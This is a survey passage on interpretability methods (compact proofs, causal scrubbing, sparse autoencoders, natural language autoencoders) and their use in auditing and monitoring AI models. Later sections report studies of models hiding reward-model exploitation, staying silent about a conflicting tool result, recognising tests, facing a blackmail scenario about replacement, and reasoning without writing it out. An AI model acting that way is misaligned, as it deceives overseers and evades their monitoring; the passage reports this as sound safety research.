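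The guarantees also provide some evidence about faithfulness. Several of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the direction that encodes a number's size. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that carry out operations from group theory, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs with better guarantees than earlier explanations had. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

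A poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because worst-case assumptions can ruin the guarantee even when the explanation is nearly right. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error, and in practice these errors mostly did not accumulate. But they had no short proof of this, so they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless.

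This problem gets worse with depth, because each layer can magnify the errors of the one before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the approach to small language models that write children's stories. It uses a *crosscoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, so it merges inputs that differ only in weaker features. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for just 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder rebuilt the activations almost as well. The guarantees were meaningful for single layers, but for a whole model the accumulated errors were still too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

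## Testing claimed equivalences and measuring what they cost

When a proof can't guarantee anything useful, researchers can still test a claimed equivalence by sampling. If an explanation treats two inputs as equivalent, they can replace an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from the other and check whether the network behaves as before. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, turned this resampling test into a general algorithm.

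### From a graph to a list of permitted swaps

The researcher first writes down a hypothesis with three parts. The first is a graph G of the network's computation, whose nodes are activations, with arrows from each activation to those it feeds into. The second is a smaller graph I, whose nodes are the variables of the explanation. The third is a correspondence that pairs each node of I with a node of G. If the researcher leaves a node of G unpaired, they are claiming that it carries no information relevant to the behaviour.

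In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers. Under the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is above 3, and D represents whether at least one of those two is above 3. The third number and activation C have no role. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so activation A from one input should work equally well for the other. Activation C can come from any input.

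Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run:

1. Draw a reference input x from the dataset and start at the output.
2. For each activation that feeds into the current node and has a partner in I, draw another input that gives the partner the same value as x does.
3. Take the activations that have no partner from one further input, drawn at random.
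4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each activation with a partner, using its new input as the reference, until you reach the network's inputs. Then compute the output from all these pieces.

One output can combine many inputs, up to 51 in Redwood's experiment on balanced parentheses. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that the variables entering each node of the interpretation graph I keep their usual joint distribution, while everything else becomes as random as possible.

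Other researchers often set an activation to zero or to its average instead. Redwood objects that this tests whether the network can work without the activation, whereas the hypothesis is only that the activation carries no relevant information. If a backup takes over when a component outputs zero, zeroing that component hardly affects performance, so the component looks irrelevant. Replacing its activation with one from another input would reveal that the network normally relies on it.

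The usual score is the share of loss recovered, as for SAEs, but the baseline is the network's loss when the researcher shuffles the correct labels among the inputs. The score isn't a true share, because it can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

The method doesn't train a map between activations and values, which removes the main way to introduce the lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Researchers still have some freedom, because they may rewrite G in any mathematically equivalent form, for instance by splitting an activation into a chosen direction and a remainder.

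### Resampling the three-digit network

We can test the threshold explanation by replacing the hidden state h(a, b) with the state for a random pair in the same class, "high" or "low", while keeping c fixed. When c is 3, the network outputs yes for four of the ten low pairs and no for the other six, so replacing a low pair's state changes the output with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Low pairs make up 10 of the 16 pairs, so the replacement changes 30% of all outputs for this value of c.

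| c | Class with mixed answers | Yes and no within the class | Answers changed, over all 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | 1 and 5 | 10.4% |
| 1 | high | 3 and 3 | 18.8% |
| 2 | none | – | 0% |
| 3 | low | 4 and 6 | 30.0% |

The average is 14.8%, which is higher than the explanation's own error rate of 12.5%. This is because the rule gives each class its most common answer, so it is wrong only on the minority, while a random replacement can also change the majority's answers. If the loss is the error rate, shuffled labels give a loss of 43.0%, and the threshold explanation recovers about 66% of it.

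Resampling within the five harmless classes ({0, 1, 2}, 3, 4, 5 and 6) changes no answers.

The calculation never used the explanation's rule, so an explanation that divided the pairs into the right classes but attached the wrong answers to those classes would get the same score. Interchange interventions would catch this mistake, because they include swaps that should change the output and compare the result with the explanation's prediction. Redwood acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests only whether the classes are right, and that some false hypotheses will pass.

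### Results on parentheses and induction

Redwood first tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the explanation, three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of open and close parentheses. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens.

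Redwood then added claims about where the heads get this information. The score was 88% with the claim about the first two heads, 84% with the claim about the third, and 72% with both. More detailed claims permit more replacements, so there are more ways for them to be wrong.

The second test was about *induction heads*, attention heads that help a language model continue repeated text. Models read text in fragments called tokens, so "Dursley" becomes " D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared and the text now ends in "Mrs. Durs", an induction head makes "ley" more likely.

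An attention head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at each earlier one, and where they match it copies a *value* forward. On the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it, so the key at "ley" contains "urs". When "urs" appears again, its query matches that key, and the value copied is "ley".

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. On text where induction is often useful, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the outputs of the two induction heads were replaced with their outputs on unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 difference, so they can't be compared with those for parentheses.

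| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads as they are | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

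The standard account was mostly right about the values but badly incomplete about the queries. The three heads in the last row often attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has almost the same effect as attending to the token itself. Redwood preferred the hypothesis in that row, although it scored five points lower than the one above it, because it makes a definite claim about what those heads do, while the one above leaves their behavior unspecified.

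### Errors that the average hides

Suppose we want to explain how often the three-digit network answers yes, which it does on 20 of the 64 inputs (31.25%). Resampling under the threshold explanation doesn't change this figure, because equal numbers of answers change from yes to no and from no to yes. The explanation is therefore perfect by this measure, even though resampling changes 14.8% of the answers.

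A reader of the appendix raised the same problem with a network that computes sin(x). If every point in the test data has the label 0, a hypothesis that turned the network into cos(x) would recover 100% of the loss, since both functions have the same average squared distance from zero. The reader proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original outputs directly.

One author replied that researchers can choose this direct comparison as the behaviour to explain, but that using it everywhere would force them to explain noise as well. Direct comparison would also miss some omissions. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation that mentions only one of the three terms gets every output right while missing two parts of the mechanism. Even so, direct comparison seems the better default for claims about what an activation encodes. Average loss makes more sense for Redwood's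 question, which was usually why a model performs well.

Errors can also make a network look better than it is. Redwood describes a game in which a model sees a number and a setting, which is equally often easy or hard. The model must guess the last bit of the number's hash (a scrambled code that the model can't compute) or answer "I don't know". A correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1 on easy, while on hard they earn 10 and lose 20. The model guesses on easy and answers "I don't know" on hard, for an average of 0.25 points.

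Suppose we falsely hypothesize that the model gives the correct answer on hard inputs. Causal scrubbing then treats a hard input whose answer is 1 as equivalent to any easy input on which the model guesses 1. As a result, a hard input receives a guess that happens to be correct about half the time, and scores 10 points. This raises the average score to about 2.6, ten times the model's actual average.

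As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. Here the adversary would add that the setting matters, which forbids swaps between the easy and hard settings, and the average falls back to 0.25. Redwood had no general method for cases where the adversary's version of G is incompatible with the original. The remedy also doesn't help with the three-digit network's yes-rate, which stays at 31.25% however finely the adversary divides the pairs.

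### Calling everything relevant

An explanation that puts every pair (a, b) in its own class allows replacing a state only with itself. These replacements change no answers, so the explanation gets a perfect score, as do the exact-sum explanation and the five classes. The test can reject a merge that changes answers, but it gives no extra credit for merging states correctly.

Redwood prefers more specific hypotheses when other things are equal, but doesn't define "specific". In the appendix, Redwood says "We don't know" how to encourage such hypotheses, and suggests limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the replacements. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether a circuit is minimal, separately from whether it preserves the model's behaviour. A similar requirement would select the five classes for h(a, b).

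### The choice of inputs and the meaning of the score

If c could be any digit from 0 to 5, resampling within the same five classes would change 4.9% of the answers, because 0, 1 and 2 would no longer be equivalent. So a perfect score supports the claimed equivalences only on the dataset used for the test.

The dataset can also be too small to test every part of the hypothesis. Redwood gives the example of text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others. Probably only one such text exists, so there is nothing to swap it with. The method also cannot separate two properties that always occur together. If every input had a = b, "the state encodes a" and "the state encodes a + b" would define the same classes.

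Redwood addresses the shortage of suitable inputs by constructing them instead of searching for them. It accepts that a hypothesis may be only partly correct when properties are correlated, and says that how much this matters depends on the reliability needed. Causal scrubbing is also limited to swapping inputs with exactly equal values, which suits categories better than continuous quantities such as temperature. Redwood had begun work on a version with looser matching.

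Even a well-run test can produce a score that is hard to interpret. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote that he didn't really know what the percentages meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether lower scores meant "missing minor factors" or "useless". He later called the metric the most reasonable one available by a wide margin, and said that poor results on it had helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability. He doubts that anyone can explain a non-toy model very faithfully, and would judge methods by their performance on practical tasks.

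Another commenter had applied a hand-made version of the test to small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the published explanations did quite well, so the method doesn't always produce low scores. Shlegeris's pessimism about large models is a forecast, which the experiments on two very small models can't confirm or refute.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The errors caused by a wrong merge may not show until the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with two-layer transformers that predict brackets in balanced strings. The training strings had 20 types of bracket and were nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. Its first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each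 position, and its second layer uses the depth to find that bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys of the second layer in two common ways. One keeps only the few directions along which these vectors vary most. The other groups the vectors into clusters and merges those in each cluster by replacing them with the cluster's centre. They then ran the simplified networks and compared their predictions with those of the original networks.

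A simplified network with only four dimensions left still made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified versions' predictions differed considerably from it. A version with eight dimensions failed on cases the original got right at nesting depths of 11 and 12, which were deeper than any in training. The simplified states apparently preserved coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that mattered only on the harder inputs.

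A third simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. The original network spreads its attention over several brackets, and Friedman and colleagues put all of it on the bracket with the highest score. The simplified version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so a researcher who trusted it would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

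They found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

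Part of the problem is that the simplification is fitted to familiar data, and Friedman and colleagues expect that including unusual inputs would sometimes help. But a feature can matter for unusual inputs and still account for very little of the variation in the activations. Methods that keep only the directions with the most variation will then drop it, even if the data includes those inputs.

### A map with impossible streets

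Networks themselves treat some inputs as equivalent, and they can do so even when the inputs correspond to different states of the world. Vafa and colleagues use two measures for their Manhattan models. *Sequence compression* is the share of routes to the same state that a model treats alike, and *sequence distinction* is the model's ability to separate routes to different states.

Distinction uses the *boundary* between two states, which is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct.

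The same scores can be used to evaluate an explanation. In the three-digit task, a continuation counts as valid if it leads to yes. The true boundary between sums of 4 and 3 contains only c = 2, since c = 3 leads to yes from both. The threshold explanation gives yes after 4 and no after 3 for both c = 2 and c = 3, so its boundary includes the correct continuation and one incorrect one. Its recall is therefore 1 and its precision is one half. The true boundary between sums of 5 and 4 is c = 1. The explanation treats these two sums as equivalent, so it misses this boundary and its recall is 0.

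To examine the taxi models' mistakes, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each model's routes implied. They used the real intersections and added a false street only when a route left no alternative. Even the model trained on random walks, the best of the three, produced streets that ran in a different direction from their label and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Occasional slips could not explain this, because when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

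The same pattern appeared in models of the board game Othello and in GPT-4. Two Othello models did about equally well on older tests, which check for legal moves and use probes to read the board. The model trained on artificial games also did well on both compression and distinction, but the one trained on championship games failed to group most openings that led to the same position. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle from Vafa and colleagues in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21.

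Later work has partly reduced the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared four training objectives on Manhattan taxi rides. Next-latent prediction did best, with a compression score of 0.71, where a perfect map would score 1, and its reconstructed map was closer to the real streets. Poor compression therefore results at least partly from the training objective. An explanation such as "the model tracks the current intersection" may be much more accurate for one transformer than for another that predicts equally well.

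### One curve in many pieces

An explanation can also split a single variable into separate parts. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* examines how SAEs handle variables that a network encodes along a curve, as in the mountain-car experiment. Each SAE feature is a straight direction, so no single feature can follow a curve.

Goodfire trained SAEs on artificial data containing spheres, rings and other shapes, and varied how many directions they could use for each reconstruction. In some cases, a few shared features acted as coordinates for the whole shape. In others, the shape "shattered", with a separate feature for every point. SAEs on real networks fell between these extremes, with each feature covering a region and partly overlapping with others, which Goodfire calls *dilution*.

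In one real example, temperature formed a single curve. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" responded at one end, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" responded at the other. Each label is accurate for its own region, but someone reading them in a long list of features would have no reason to suspect that they belong to one scale.

Resampling can't detect this error. If an SAE had a separate feature for each sum from 0 to 6, swapping states within each feature's class would change none of the three-digit network's answers. But the features, used as labels, would leave out the order of the sums, and adding c to a label requires knowing where it falls in that order.

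To address this, Goodfire groups features by the statistics of when they respond together, then examines the shape each group spans. This recovered several curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Goodfire doubts that repairing SAE features afterwards is the most efficient approach, and is designing models to find such shapes directly.

### Different causes, the same contribution

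Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and so to merge inputs that should be kept apart. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reconsidered these neurons by examining both what makes them fire and what they add to the model's output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the answer to the second prompt is John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention the name.

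The contribution is constant partly because of how neurons work. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total, so two firings can differ only in strength and sign. The neuron in the example adds "John" through negative activations, which push in the opposite direction from positive ones.

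Whether the fixed vector stands for a single concept is a separate, empirical question. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure describes individual firings, not how often unrelated inputs need the same word.

Later layers can still use the same contribution differently in different contexts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They classified neurons by these roles first and by the similarity of the triggering texts second. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did have several.

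Conversely, a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reports groups of features that look alike by the usual descriptions, such as the output words they directly promote and the texts that activate them most strongly, but have different causal effects. Similar direct contributions therefore don't establish that two features are interchangeable. A researcher has to intervene on the features to test that.

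Two inputs can thus have equivalent effects on the output but quite different causes. Treating the two "John" prompts as the same for this neuron is harmless if the goal is to predict the next word. But if someone used the neuron to detect questions about password cracking, prompts about the Bible would trigger false alarms.

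## Explanations of activations written in ordinary language

A feature's label describes one component of an activation, so readers have to combine many labels to interpret the whole activation. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead turns the whole activation into a few snippets of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to audit Anthropic's models.

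### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one word, and its output is four or five short snippets. The *reconstructor* takes only this text as input and produces an estimate of the activation. It includes the model's layers only up to the one the activation came from, with a linear map added at the end.

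If V(h) is the text and R turns text back into a vector, training tries to minimise

E[|h − R(V(h))|²].

V is an explanation map like τ, but its values are passages of text. Unlike the rule r, which had to return the network's output, R has to return the activation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser generates descriptions and learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely. This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

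The researchers took two measures against this. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" there, and the researchers trained both copies on these lists. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to its starting style. Both measures favour fluent English, whether or not it is true. The lists are also one model's guesses about another's processing, so they train the verbaliser to produce plausible accounts from the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

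They score reconstruction by the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − E[|h − R(V(h))|²] / E[|h − h̄|²],

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Eshbaugh's linearity score has the same form but compares outputs. The preliminary training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### How informative the text became

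Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to compare the text with, so the researchers built five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. They trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For all three, test results improved as FVE rose.

Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The three models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but FVE is evidently a poor guide to which of two models' NLAs is more informative. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for tracking one NLA's progress than for showing that NLAs are needed.

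The two copies might also have developed a private code that hid information from readers in harmless-looking words. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text, though the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

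### Audits and their independent checks

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

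This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained faulty examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. They later found such examples.

In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this account by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy,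 not that it had planned to deceive, but the attribution graph doesn't settle whether this interpretation is right.

The researchers tested other descriptions by intervening on the model's activations. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

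A similar edit tested a claim about rewards. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer, so its effect is harder to explain as promoting a word. However, the setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

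### Signs that a model suspects a test

Auditors want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions as aware, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

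Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its belief. Steering the model towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They conclude that the measure can be used to compare conditions but does not give the probability that the model thinks it is in a test.

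They also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a version of Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this version to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could identify this motive without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had read documents about the biases, so its verbaliser might have recalled those documents from its own weights instead of reading the information from the activation. However, NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, which counts against this explanation because the layer should matter less if the verbaliser were only recalling documents. Earlier work had also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers.

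### False statements in the text

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check individual claims against the original passages. General claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the passage. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to check by other means.

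They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify a particular claim. All of this evidence concerns claims about the input. Readers can't check claims about the model's reasoning against the passage, and the verbaliser, as a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

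### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score, however high, does not test claims about a model's reasoning. They imagine a description with two clauses: the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news.

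The clause about the words *identifies* the activation, while the clause about bad news *characterises* what the activation does. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to work from. If so, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might also leave it unchanged. An intervention could distinguish the three versions, because only the original predicts that changing the activation will affect how the model delivers bad news.

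Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that a characterising clause can affect the reconstruction. When it does, the clause raises the score if it moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not the clause is true. They find the same pattern in the deletion experiment, where false claims related to the passage contributed more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims.

One version of the three-digit network makes the gap measurable. Its hidden state is (a + b, 10b), and the later layers use only the first number. Suppose that one text gives only b, another gives only a + b, and the reconstructor makes the best possible guess from each. (These figures use the raw states, whereas NLAs first scale every activation to the same length.)

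| Text gives | FVE | Answers a reader could predict, given c |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.99 | 52 of 64 |
| a + b | 0.51 | 64 of 64 |

The network ignores the number 10b, but 10b varies far more than a + b and so dominates the squared error. The text that gives b is therefore almost perfectly faithful to the activation as a vector, even though it omits a + b, which determines the answer. The text that gives a + b would score better on minimal fidelity, which compares outputs. A high FVE also indicates a form of fidelity, but to the activation itself rather than to its causal role.

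Šekrst and Geld compare the problem with experiments on *choice blindness*. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants fluently explained a choice they had not made. The researchers needed a separate record of the choice to tell that these explanations were wrong.

### Testing the claim separately

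This argument is not decisive, because people don't accept descriptions based on the score alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case studies with other evidence, including steering, an attribution graph and the faulty training data. SAE training also rewards reconstruction, and researchers likewise have to test the labels afterwards. An NLA can even make the test easier, because researchers can edit a phrase in the description to get a steering vector.

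Šekrst and Geld accept this reply and build on it. They propose that an auditor edit the characterising clause and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for the clause, and the auditor should mark the clause as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts. They also propose reporting identifying and characterising claims separately, and publishing the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate for the rest.

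Steering has to meet the same standards here as elsewhere. The experiment on rewards used a random vector as its control, but Eftekharizadeh's work on multiple-choice questions shows that such a control can rule out little. A stricter control would edit an unrelated claim by a similar amount. Šekrst and Geld add that the model may respond to the edited vector as it would to a new instruction. In that case, the result would show that the state affects which number the model chooses, but not that the state is a belief about rewards.

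They raise a similar objection to the work on test awareness. A state that encoded how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the same changes in conditions as a belief about being tested. The two coding sessions that the NLA flagged support their caution, because both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure may partly pick up the topic. However, the measure stayed low on real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around safeguards, which can look a lot like alignment tests.

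Šekrst and Geld go further and say independent checks are unavailable for hidden goals, deception and test awareness, which are the cases that matter most. This seems too strong. Nobody can observe a model's belief, but a claim about it can still be tested against the model's behaviour. If a model behaves well because it represents the situation as a test, suppressing that representation should make it behave worse, as happened in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a result would not prove that "belief" is the right word, but an auditor often doesn't need to settle that.

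### Training models to report the results of experiments

A different way to get truthful text is to train on answers that somebody has already checked. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran existing interpretability methods on a target model and trained a second model, the *explainer*, to produce the results in words. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model. It learned three tasks:

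- **Feature descriptions:** given a direction in the target's activations, describe the inputs that activate it.
- **Activation patching:** given a prompt and an activation from another prompt, predict whether inserting that activation will change the target's output, and to what.
- **Input ablation:** given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", predict whether removing the hint will change the target's answer, and to what.

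The correct patching explanation for the swap that raised the three-digit network's total from 5 to 7 would be "the answer changes to yes".

Li, Guo and colleagues asked whether a model explains itself better than another model can explain it. The description scores in the table measure how well a third model can predict activations from the description, as a correlation multiplied by 100. The other scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

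| Task | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing SAE features | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 40.6 |
| Describing whole activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 14.6 |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 33.1 |

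The other model is Qwen3-8B for Llama targets and a Llama model for Qwen3-8B. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on feature descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

In the last row, however, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li, Guo and colleagues point out that each explainer still did better on itself than on the other model, and they attribute Llama's low scores to a general weakness at the task. That may be right, but their original hypothesis was that a model explains itself better than other models can, and they have replaced it with a weaker one.

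Accurate predictions don't always show that the explainer read the activation. On the patching task, removing the activation from the explainer's input lowered the score only from 64.0 to 59.9 for Qwen and from 48.6 to 45.2 for Llama. Most of the time, the explainer could apparently work out the answer from the prompt and the location of the change.

In Šekrst and Geld's terms, a feature description only identifies a direction, since it gives the inputs that activate the direction and not what the direction does. The patching and ablation tasks train the explainer on causal claims and penalise false ones, which an NLA's training never does. However, the explainer can learn only from questions that existing methods can answer, and if a method is systematically wrong, the explainer learns to repeat the method's mistakes.

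The feature labels already show this problem. They came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of labels for SAE features, and many were poor. The trained explainer scored slightly higher than the labels it learned from, 45.1 against 43.3. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that received the lowest possible mark for agreement with the labels, and found that only 27% of the errors were real failures of the explainer. The rest came mostly from bad labels, inconsistent marking and features that were rarely active. Even the prediction score is not fully independent of the labels, because the model that makes the predictions was also trained on Neuronpedia's labels.

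Patching results are stronger evidence because they record how the target model behaved when someone changed its activations. But each result describes only one intervention, and an explainer can correctly predict many results without identifying what the activation represents.

### Monitoring in December 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was focusing on present-day safety work, including monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words. Lindsey wrote that concern about models' written reasoning had made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

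NLAs also required a lot of computation when they appeared in May. Describing one activation took about 500 tokens of text, so it was impractical to cover every word of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and auditors had to choose which parts to examine.

An alarm from a monitor that relied on NLAs would give investigators a claim to test, but the absence of an alarm would be much weaker evidence. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and has a chance to blackmail him. The NLA's descriptions indicated a possible test less often than Opus 4.6's own responses did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points from each long response. But the descriptions did not mention a test even at the words next to the model's own remark about one.
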